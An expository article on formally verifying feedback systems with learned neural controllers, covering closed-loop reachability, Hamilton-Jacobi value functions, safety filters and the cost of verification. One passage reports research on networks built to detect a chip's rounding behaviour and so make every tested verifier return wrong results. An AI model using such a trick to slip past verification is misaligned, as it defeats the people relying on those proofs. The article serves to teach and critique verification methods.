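# Formal verification of feedback systems with learned components

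## Feedback loops, learned components and formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that every behaviour allowed by a model of a system meets a stated requirement. It developed around software, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof that a program with several processes running at once never locks up. A feedback system, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, acts, changes its surroundings, and then acts again in response to the change. Increasingly, one part of such a system is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers set by training on data. A proof about the whole system has to cover the network, its surroundings, and how each affects the other over time.

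### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another car and must not come too close, is a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. It is one of the test problems from a yearly contest for verification tools that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

The state of a modelled system is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the system evolves. Here the state is the position, speed and acceleration of each of the two cars, so its dimension, the number of variables in it, is six. It does not include the slope of the road, so every road in this model is flat.

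The policy, or controller, is the rule that maps the information available to the system to its next action. In the cruise problem, the policy is a neural network. Every tenth of a second it receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed) and returns an acceleration command. A disturbance is any influence that the policy does not control and that is limited only by a stated bound. The obvious example is the behaviour of the driver in front. The contest considers one scenario, in which that driver brakes suddenly with a command of −2, but one could instead require a proof that covers every command between −2 and 0, even if the command changes from step to step.

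The policy and its surroundings taken together, each reacting to the other, make up the closed loop. In discrete time, where t counts control steps, one line describes it:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t)), w(t))

Here x is the state, u the policy, w the disturbance and f the dynamics, which in this case are the physics of the two cars. The state appears twice on the right-hand side because it affects the next state both directly, since a moving car keeps moving, and through the policy.

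The simplest version of f multiplies each quantity's rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the quantity's current value. A car at 30 metres per second then advances 3 metres in a tenth of a second. The acceleration moves gradually towards the commanded value. In the benchmark its rate of change is −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where a is the acceleration, c the command and v the speed. A car cruising at 30 metres per second that receives a braking command of −2 therefore has an acceleration of only −0.41 one step later, and needs about half a second to reach two thirds of the commanded braking.

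### The learned component

An engineer could write a cruise controller by hand, as a rule that anyone can read and dispute. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) describes the usual rule for a similar car: if the gap is at least the safe distance, drive at the set speed; otherwise, control the spacing.

A neural network has no such text. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard form, in which each layer takes the vector of numbers z from the previous layer and computes σ(Wz + b). W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually the "ReLU", which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b until the outputs fit the data. The cruise network has five inputs, five layers of 20 neurons and one output, which makes 1,720 weights and 101 offsets.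 No single weight represents the gap or the decision to brake, and changing one can shift the output across a wide range of traffic situations.

The network's weights are all stored in a file and define an exact function, which makes proof possible. But the network is hard to read, so the proof has to come from a computer working through the arithmetic rather than from a person inspecting the rule.

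### What a proof needs

A formal guarantee needs a model of the system, a requirement, and a sound method, meaning one that never certifies a system as safe when its model violates the requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls these the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, and defines the guarantee as relative to the world model.

For the car, the model consists of the equations of motion and the network. The requirement is that the gap stay at or above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. States with a smaller gap form the failure set, which the system must never enter. The horizon, the length of time the guarantee covers, is five seconds, or fifty control steps. The proof must hold for every starting state in which the lead car is between positions 90 and 110 at a speed of 32 to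 32.2, and the following car is between 10 and 11 at 30 to 30.2. The starting gap is therefore at least 79 metres, and the required distance is about 52. All four tools in the 2026 contest proved the requirement. Their proofs do not cover a start at speed 35, an icy road, or anything after the first five seconds.

A simulation, by contrast, follows one starting state along one course of events, while the range above contains infinitely many starting states. Road tests have the advantage of not needing a mathematical model, but they rely on the future resembling the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until human drivers get used to such vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them. Test miles driven before that change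 do not capture this feedback effect.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, measured how much simulation can miss. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its original design used a very large table of rules, which a later proposal compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran started from the collision states and computed backwards which earlier states lead to them. This search usually found a collision in under a minute. They then ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters. For aircraft that start at different altitudes and converge, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, or about one per 21 million encounters. The own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of these simulated collisions, while the backward search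 found a collision at 964. Uniform random sampling is a weak test, and a directed search for failures, known as falsification, would do better, but it cannot prove the system safe if it finds none.

### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verification tool returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it has a proof covering every allowed behaviour. "Falsified" means it has a counterexample, a specific allowed behaviour that breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means it has neither. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple counterexample. The claim is that the function f(x) = x returns at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is in that range but returns 0.99, so the claim is false.

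Liu and colleagues call a tool sound if the property holds whenever the tool answers "holds". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A complete tool never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when one exists. Definitions vary between authors. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls an algorithm "sound" only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are valid.

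Most "unknown" verdicts come from approximation. To save time, a tool computes an enclosure, a simpler set that contains every state the closed loop can enter and may be larger. If the enclosure stays clear of the failure set, the system is safe. If the two overlap, the tool returns "unknown", because the overlap may include states the system can reach or only states added by the approximation. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence of either danger or safety. In the contest of Sasaki and colleagues, simulations of a spacecraft docking problem look fine, yet the two tools that reported a result both returned "unknown", one of them because its enclosure grew uncontrollably over the forty seconds.

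A program that implements a sound verification method can still give wrong answers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest that awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Three of the seven ranked tools still gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers included artificial problems with known answers because verifiers "may contain bugs". They also found counterexamples that broke the requirement on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently.

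Rounding is a more serious problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about a network with exact arithmetic does not carry over to the same network on a real chip. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the chip's operations and change their output accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An ordinary cruise controller contains no such mechanism, so the result matters most where someone might want to deceive the verifier. Even elsewhere, though, a claim of soundness should specify the arithmetic it covers.

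### A network alone and a network in the loop

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns a network in isolation. The user specifies a region X of inputs and a region Y of acceptable outputs, and the tool checks that every input in X leads to an output in Y. For the car, the property might be that the network commands full braking whenever the gap is below the required distance. A well-known property for ACAS Xu requires a turn command if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each check involves a single run of the network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this open-loop verification. In closed-loop verification, the network's output changes the state, which supplies the next input. In the cruise problem, the network runs fifty times in succession over the horizon, and each input after the first depends partly on the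 network's earlier outputs.

Passing the isolated check of the braking property does not ensure that the system keeps the required distance. A controller that holds full speed until the gap falls below that distance, and only then brakes as hard as it can, passes the check for every input. Yet it violates the actual requirement every time the rule applies, because by then the gap is already too small and the brakes need another half second to take hold.

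Bak and Tran found the same thing in the aircraft system, under assumptions that favoured it: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. In one of their collisions, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, as it should, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. They did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the networks run, so a manufacturer who wanted the guarantee would have to use that version.

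Small errors can also accumulate around the loop, even when each individual output is good. Suppose that each pass multiplies the existing deviation by 1.1 and that the network adds a fresh error e every time. After fifty steps the deviation is about 1,160 times e, whereas with a factor of 0.9 it never exceeds 10 times e. This factor is a property of the whole loop, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the network alone.

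Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a well-behaved physical system does not always keep the factor below one. They consider a policy that learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, without knowledge of the dynamics. Deviations die out quickly in their systems, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. Yet in some families of problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the length of the horizon, than its errors on the expert's data. The recordings are compatible with two different systems, and any policy that copies the expert closely enough destabilises one of them. This is a worst case, and the same work shows that sufficiently varied recordings avoid it, so the theorem does not imply that any particular controller will fail. But imitation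 is common practice (the pendulum and airplane controllers in the contest of Sasaki and colleagues learned that way), and the theorem shows that a small error per step does not guarantee a small error overall.

Proving properties of a closed loop takes more computation than analysing a network alone, so it is feasible only for smaller systems. No network in that contest has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, though tools can analyse larger ones in isolation.

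### Continuous time and hybrid systems

Real cars move continuously. A continuous-time model gives the rate of change of the state, dx/dt = f(x, u, w), and the requirement has to hold at every instant. Checks at separate moments can miss violations between them. Bak and Tran looked for collisions once per second, in a model where each aircraft may fly at up to 1,200 feet per second and a collision means a horizontal distance under 500 feet. Two aircraft meeting head-on could cross the whole danger zone between checks. The collisions they found are still valid, but their proof covers only the moments they checked. They note that enlarging the starting set to allow for motion between checks can extend the method to continuous time.

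Most systems with a digital controller combine continuous and discrete time. The car moves continuously, while the network reads its inputs every tenth of a second and holds its command constant between readings. A system that combines continuous change with discrete jumps is called a hybrid system. The textbook example is a thermostat, where the temperature drifts and the heater switches on and off. ACAS Xu is another example, since it switches among its 45 networks according to the previous advisory and the time left.

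How a modeller treats the jumps can change the verification result. In one contest problem, a network must bring a pendulum within a certain range of angles after half a second and keep it there until the end of the first second. Three tools modelled a controller that updates every twentieth of a second, and verified that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, and it falsified the requirement with a simulated run in which the pendulum enters the range too late. The results are consistent because they concern different closed loops.

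Even the question of whether a hybrid system can ever enter a given state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Practical tools therefore restrict the class of dynamics, check only a finite horizon, or sometimes return "unknown".

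## What it means to guarantee safety over time

The guarantee for the cruise controller is that the gap will not become too small within five seconds. A car may also have to reach a destination, or avoid obstacles for as long as it drives. These requirements treat time differently and need different kinds of proof.

### Safety, reaching a goal, and both at once

A safety requirement says that the system must never enter the failure set. A reach requirement says that it must enter a goal set at some point, and a reach-avoid requirement says that it must do so without entering the failure set first. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of task a score that is positive when a run of the system succeeds. The scores use two functions of the state x. The margin ℓ(x) measures how far x is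 from failure, for instance as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative inside the failure set. The function r(x) is positive inside the goal set and negative outside it.

| Requirement | Example | Score of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never touch another car | The smallest ℓ over the horizon |
| Reach | Be in the parking bay at some moment | The largest r over the horizon |
| Reach-avoid | Get into the bay without touching a car first | For each moment, take the smaller of r then and the smallest ℓ so far; the score is the largest of these |
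| Terminal | Be in the bay at exactly noon | The value of r at the final moment |

Hirsch and colleagues point out that a reach-avoid formulation cannot express either the safety task or the terminal task, so it is not the general case. Its score also excludes everything after the system reaches its target, so a car that parks safely and rolls into a wall a minute later still meets the requirement.

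Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements with explicit time limits. In this notation, the cruise requirement is:

G[0,5] (gap − 10 − 1.4·v ≥ 0)

G stands for "globally" and means that the condition in brackets holds at every moment between 0 and 5 seconds. F, for "finally", would mean that it holds at some moment in the interval, and U, for "until", expresses reach-avoid. These formulas also have a score, called robustness, which here is the smallest value of gap − 10 − 1.4v during the five seconds. In the least favourable starting state of the contest problem, the expression begins at about 26.7 metres, so a robustness of 3 would mean that the car's margin had shrunk by almost 24 metres.

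A safety violation happens at a definite moment, but without a time limit, no finite recording can show that a system will never reach its goal. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the policy picks the next state and must eventually reach 1. The goal is always one step away from state 0, so a policy that only makes sure the goal stays reachable can pick 0 forever. The paper's solution is a timer that forces completion. Safety doesn't have this problem, because a system that always keeps the ability to avoid failure does avoid it.

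*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) requires safety over an unbounded horizon, meaning at all future times, because a robot's mission usually lasts longer than the period over which the robot plans and predicts.

### A car that has not crashed yet

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) illustrates the basic difficulty with a car approaching stopped traffic. Let the state be the distance d to the traffic and the speed v, and let the failure set be d < 0. A car that can brake at b = 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s.

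Now suppose the car is 30 metres away at that speed. It has not collided, and it will not collide in the next tenth of a second, because at 20 m/s it covers only 2 metres in that time. But even if it brakes fully from this moment, it reaches the traffic after two seconds, at √(400 − 2·5·30) = 10 m/s. A monitor that checks only for collisions now or at the next control step would not flag this state.

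*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives a similar example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road afterwards, but it may be in a state from which it can no longer stay there.

Whether the state at 30 metres counts as safe depends on the horizon. For each horizon, the table gives the car's smallest distance to the traffic if it brakes fully from the start. Negative numbers show how far past the rear of the traffic the car would travel if nothing were in the way.

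| Horizon | Starting 30 m away | Starting 50 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 0 m | 20 m |
| 3 seconds | −7.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 4 seconds or more | −10 m | 10 m |

For the car at 30 metres, a one-second guarantee would be correct but wouldn't help the driver. After four seconds the car has stopped, or would have, so extending the guarantee beyond that adds nothing.

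### Reachable, invariant and safe sets

One way to check a whole range of behaviour is to compute the forward reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. Suppose that patches of water reduce the braking to between 4 and 5 m/s², and that the car starts braking fully at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the traffic. It then comes to rest between 0 and 10 metres from the traffic. The reachable set contains all these resting places and every state on the way to them, and none of these states has d < 0.

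Working backwards from the failure set gives the backward reachable tube. It contains every state from which, whatever the controller does, some allowed disturbance brings the system into the failure set within the horizon. With reliable brakes and an unbounded horizon, these are the states with d < v²/10. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005), a basic text in the field, describes the tube for two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The tube extends many miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

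The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses "set" only for states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon, and "tube" for states that lead to failure at any time before then. Mitchell and colleagues call the tube a set. The distinction matters because two aircraft could fly through each other's protected zone and be well apart again at the end. To avoid counting such trajectories as safe, Mitchell and colleagues allow the disturbance to freeze the motion once a trajectory has entered the failure set, so that the controller cannot steer it out the other side.

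An invariant set is a set that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If it contains the starting state and no failure state, the system is safe for all time, and the proof only has to cover a single step from each state in the set. A set is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it, and Hsu and colleagues call it a safe set if it also contains no failure state. Finding a safe set is easy. For example, a robot at rest in a static room, touching nothing, can stay safe by never moving, though, as they note, buyers may not want such a robot.

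The maximal safe set contains all states from which some policy can avoid failure under every allowed disturbance. For the car with reliable brakes, it is the set of states where d ≥ v²/10. The state at 30 metres is outside this set, so no policy can guarantee that the car will avoid failure, even though it has not failed yet.

It proves the general case, which covers systems with random disturbances. If such a system starts outside the set, no policy that acts on the current state keeps it safe for all time with probability one.

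The word order in "some policy, whatever the disturbance" matters because it requires a single policy that works against every disturbance. Suppose that a lorry ahead is about to swerve left or right, and that a driver must choose a lane before seeing which. For each swerve there is a lane that avoids it, but no lane avoids both, so the driver has no guarantee of safety. Unlike a fixed plan, a policy can respond to what has happened so far, but it cannot depend on future disturbances. The car with the unreliable brakes therefore has to allow for 4 m/s² throughout, and needs 50 metres. At 45 metres it is outside the maximal safe set, even though it would stop 5 metres short on a dry road.

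In continuous time, the analysis must also specify what information the control and the disturbance can each depend on at each instant. Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance depend on the controller's current action, but not on its future ones. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage over a controller that reacts to the state, so the computed tube may be too large but never too small. Bansal and colleagues explain that the assumption is made because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, even though a real disturbance such as wind does not respond to a pilot's inputs.

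### The safety value function

The maximal safe set answers a yes-or-no question about each state. Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the theory of such games in the 1950s, showed that one can replace a question of this kind with a numerical one: instead of asking whether a pursuer catches an evader, ask how close the pursuer gets. For safety, the number is the smallest margin over the whole future, and the safety value function gives the best result that a policy can secure:

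V(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ(x(t)) for t ≥ 0, starting from x

For the car with reliable brakes, the best policy is to brake fully, so V = d − v²/10. This gives 10 for the car at 50 metres and −10 for the car at 30 metres, as in the last row of the table. The maximal safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0.

The definition ranges over infinitely long futures, but one can split off the first step. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is less. Nothing can change the margin now. From the next state onwards, the problem is the same as before with a new starting point, so V already gives its answer. The result is the Isaacs equation, where u is a single action, w a disturbance and f the dynamics:

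V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The term ℓ(x) makes a current failure count even if the system could recover later. V(f(x, u, w)) is the best margin still obtainable after one step. The minimum over w takes the worst disturbance for each action, and the maximum over u selects the action whose worst case is best.

The car at 50 metres and 20 m/s illustrates the equation. If it brakes fully for a tenth of a second, it moves 1.975 metres and slows to 19.5 m/s, so V stays at 48.025 − 38.025 = 10. If it keeps its speed instead, it moves 2 metres and V falls to 8.

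V appears on both sides of this fixed-point equation, which has more than one solution. If no state has a margin below −50, for example, the constant −50 is also a solution, though it would mark every state as unsafe. The usual computation avoids such solutions by starting from V = ℓ, the correct answer for a horizon of zero, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each application adds one step to the horizon and can only lower the values, which settle at the largest solution. According to Hsu and colleagues, the values typically settle in finitely many steps. For a car at 20 m/s with ten steps per second, this takes forty steps.

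If the policy is a trained network, the maximum over u disappears, and the same equation gives that policy's value. A network that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so its value at 50 metres is −30, although V is 10. The collision is due to the network, since a better policy would have avoided it.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

When the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. In the notation of Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, with a horizon that ends at time T, it reads:

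min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V = ℓ at time T

H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and ∇V lists the slopes of V along each state variable. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and H is the best rate the controller can guarantee. Under the equation, either the margin is at its smallest now, so V = ℓ, or V stays constant along the path that results when both sides play optimally.

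For the car, V has slope 1 in distance and −v/5 in speed. With braking a, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −a, so V changes at the rate −v + va/5. This rate is zero under full braking and −20 per second when the car holds its speed at 20 m/s, which matches the loss of 2 in a tenth of a second. The equation therefore gives the safe action as well as the value.

Mitchell and colleagues proved that the backward reachable tube is the set of states where V ≤ 0, so all other states are safe. They count a margin of exactly zero as failure. V can have creases where its slopes do not exist, so the theorem concerns the "viscosity solution", a generalised solution to the equation that allows for such points. They checked their program on a collision problem with two vehicles and three state variables, for which the exact answer is known. Margellos and Lygeros (2009) developed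 a corresponding method for reach-avoid requirements in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*.

The 2005 theorem lacked a condition. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, including Tomlin, showed that the velocities available to the disturbance must form a convex set, meaning that any push between two possible pushes is also possible. In their counterexample, an object moves steadily towards a single forbidden point. The disturbance can push it left or right at full strength but cannot stay neutral, and the controller can push equally hard. The controller waits until the object is slightly off line, then pushes it further that way. The disturbance can at best cancel that push, so the object misses the point. But the miss can be arbitrarily small, so V is zero and the old theorem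 wrongly counts the state as unsafe. The error affects only states where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues see no immediate concern for practitioners.

Numerical error is a more practical limit. Programs solve the equation on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme, unlike some rival ones, did not guarantee on which side of the true boundary its error would fall. So although the mathematical result is exact, a computed V near zero does not prove which side of the boundary the state is on. The solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) give the example of a warehouse robot that faces a rearranged floor plan, and train a network to supply V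 without a new computation.

### The safety filter

A car that always took the action with the highest V would be safe but would rarely reach its destination. A safety filter lets another policy choose the actions and intervenes only when necessary. It has three parts. The fallback policy's only objective is to avoid failure. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action. The intervention rule applies the proposed action if it passes the check, and the fallback's action otherwise.

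Let Ω be the set of states from which the fallback, if it takes over and stays in control, avoids the failure set forever under every allowed disturbance. The monitor passes an action u in state x only if f(x, u, w) lies in Ω for every allowed w. The claim is that a system starting in Ω never fails, whatever actions the driving policy proposes.

The proof is by induction on time. The system starts in Ω. Suppose it is in Ω at step t. The monitor checks whether the proposed action keeps the system in Ω, so if the action passes, the next state is in Ω. Otherwise the fallback acts. Since the fallback can keep the system safe forever from the current state, it can also do so from any state its first action can lead to, so the next state is again in Ω. The system is therefore in Ω at every step, and Ω contains no failure states.

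This argument does not depend on the driving policy, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody has analysed. The monitor can also reject some safe actions, because the fallback then acts and the proof still holds.

Suppose a network holds the car at 20 m/s, starting 50 metres from the traffic, and the fallback is full braking. The filter passes five steps, which bring the car to 40 metres. A sixth would leave it 38 metres away, which is less than its stopping distance of 40 metres, so the filter brakes and the car stops just as it reaches the traffic. With a fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the filter would have to act at 80 metres. The proof holds for either fallback, but the filter overrides the network much more with the weaker one. The least restrictive filter uses V itself. It passes any action that keeps V at or above zero under the worst disturbance, and otherwise takes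 the action that maximises this worst-case value.

Abrupt switching can make the control input oscillate rapidly. Wabersich and colleagues tested a switching filter on a simulated upright pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. For the first six seconds, the incoming commands alternated between full torque in opposite directions. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but the torque chattered at the edge of the safe set, and that set covered only a small part of the permitted states.

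Many filters never compute Ω. They simulate the fallback from the next state and check that it brings the system into a known safe invariant set, such as standing still. The simulation has to end in such a set. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a study of filters with several fallbacks, points out that a fallback checked over a finite horizon does not by itself ensure that the filter will still have a permissible action later. A filter that checked only one second of braking would let the car continue at 20 m/s until it was 18 metres from the traffic, and the car would then hit the traffic at almost 15 m/s. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) contains an induction like the one above for planned sequences of commands that slow a robot down until it is in a safe invariant set.

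The same idea works in a building the robot has not yet mapped. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that rejects any action after which the robot could no longer stop within the space it knows to be free. If nothing in the building moves, the known free space can only grow, so an earlier plan for stopping remains valid.

As the two-state example showed, a system can keep a goal reachable without ever reaching it. This is why So and colleagues built filters that enforce a whole temporal-logic requirement. In their test with a small drone, a filter that enforced only safety prevented collisions, but the drone failed to complete the rest of its task.

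### What the proof assumes

The induction is short because its assumptions carry most of the weight.

- The system starts in Ω. A filter that someone switches on at 30 metres and 20 m/s cannot prevent the collision.
- The real next state is always one that the model allows. If ice cuts the braking to 2.5 m/s² and the model does not include ice, the filter still waits until 40 metres, and the car hits the traffic at about 14 m/s.
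- The filter knows the state. Lin and colleagues note that the standard theory chooses each action on the basis of the true state, so one cannot simply add sensor error to the disturbances. If the error has a known bound, the monitor can check every state compatible with the reading, at the price of earlier intervention.
- The filter acts in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates and enough lead time for sensing and switching delays among the practical requirements. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 6 metres.
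- The failure set includes everything that must not happen, and no failure occurs between two control steps.
- Whenever the monitor passes an action, the fallback really can keep the system safe from then on. This is the hardest condition to meet, because it concerns every allowed disturbance over an unlimited future. A learned approximation of V does not meet it without further checks, since an error in the wrong direction makes the monitor pass an unsafe action.

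## Why the cost of a guarantee grows with dimension

The usual program for computing the safety value function V works on a grid of states. Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, the technique of computing such functions one step at a time, found in the 1950s that the size of that grid was an obstacle. In the preface to a 1956 report, which Ellis (2024) quotes in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, he warned that solving such problems with many variables is "quite definitely not routine". He named the problem the curse of dimensionality, a phrase that now refers to any computing requirement that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

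### Counting grid points

Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) show in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that if each of N variables can take M values, the grid has M^N points. With M = 100, they considered one variable easy and two feasible, but three variables need a million stored values, more than the computers of the day could hold. The table continues their count, at 8 bytes per value.

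| Variables | Example | Grid values | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car braking behind stopped traffic | 10^4 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | One car steering on a plane (position and heading) | 10^6 | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | The cruise control problem | 10^12 | 8 terabytes |
| 9 | Three steering cars | 10^18 | 8 million terabytes |
| 12 | Four steering cars | 10^24 | 8 trillion terabytes |

Any phone can now store the grid that was too large for Bellman and Dreyfus, but a million times more memory makes room for only three more variables. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables. They use the three steering cars as an example of a problem beyond that limit.

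Bellman and Dreyfus wanted to use more computing time to save "memory capacity, which does not exist". They stored the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the function instead of a table of its values. In five variables, a polynomial of degree 10 has 3,003 coefficients, while the grid has 10^10 points. They tested this on a problem with one variable, where the two methods agreed closely (1.782 against 1.77 at one end of the range, 8.666 against 8.67 at the other). But the comparison gives no bound on the error elsewhere, and a polynomial is smooth, so it can't exactly reproduce the creases that a safety value function can have. Later work replaces the polynomial with a neural network, which has the same weakness.

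*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to steer a simulated car around obstacles. The car's physical state has three variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points. The model, however, receives a written description of the scene, which it represents as 370 lists of 1,024 numbers, for a total of 378,880 variables. A grid with the same spacing would have 10^757,760 points. Even with two points per variable, the number of points would have more than 114,000 digits. Polynomials do not help much either, since a polynomial of degree 2 in that many variables already has about 72 billion coefficients.

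Almost none of those grid points correspond to any description of a road. The text depends on where the car is, so the states that occur form a tiny part of the space. A verifier could exploit this only if it had a usable description of that part, and a grid on the 378,880 numbers does not provide one.

The curse of dimensionality applies to any method that relies only on a limit on how steeply V can change, whether or not it uses a grid. Evaluating V at one state then gives information only about nearby states, so a small pocket of unsafe states could lie anywhere between the evaluated points. Ruling this out requires an evaluation in every neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the dimension. Any method that does better has to use some further fact about the system.

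### Four different costs

Dimension often gets the blame for failures that have other causes. At least four things make verification expensive, and they affect different methods.

| Source of the cost | Methods that suffer most | Methods that largely avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of state variables | Grids for V; splitting the starting states into small boxes | Methods for affine systems |
| Size of the network | Exact checks of the network | Grids, which run the network once per point |
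| Error accumulating over the horizon | Enclosures built step by step | Invariant sets, which need a proof for only one step |
| Branching from discrete choices | Tools that follow each sequence of choices | Grids, which keep one value per state |

**Network size.** The cruise controller's network has only five inputs but a hundred ReLU neurons. If we fix which neurons pass their input on and which output zero, the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. But a hundred neurons allow 2^100 patterns (about 10^30).

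Deciding whether some input in a region bounded by linear constraints leads to a neural network output in another such region is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof, as Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) recount in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. This means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case the pattern of active and inactive neurons, but a "no" need not have one. It also means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers have such proofs. No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

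Verification is hard because a ReLU network can evaluate logical formulas. Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a formula, with clauses such as "A or B or not C", is a standard NP-complete problem. To encode it, the network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with parts p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if any part is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also outputs x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these extra outputs 0 and all the clauses 1. A fast checker for every ReLU network could therefore also solve every such formula quickly.

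This is the worst case. Over a small region of inputs, many neurons never switch, so a tool can rule out most of the patterns at once. The problem barely affects a grid computation for a trained policy, which only evaluates the network at each grid point, so a network ten times larger takes about ten times as much computation.

Error accumulates over time. If a tool's enclosure becomes 5% wider than necessary at each control step, it is about 11 times too wide after the cruise problem's fifty steps and 300 million times too wide after four hundred. At that point the verdict will be "unknown" however few variables there are. More variables tend to make this worse. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, note that methods with guaranteed bounds on every intermediate value often fail on large systems for this reason. They also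 report that one leading approach to nonlinear systems, which encloses trajectories with polynomials plus an error interval, scales to around ten variables.

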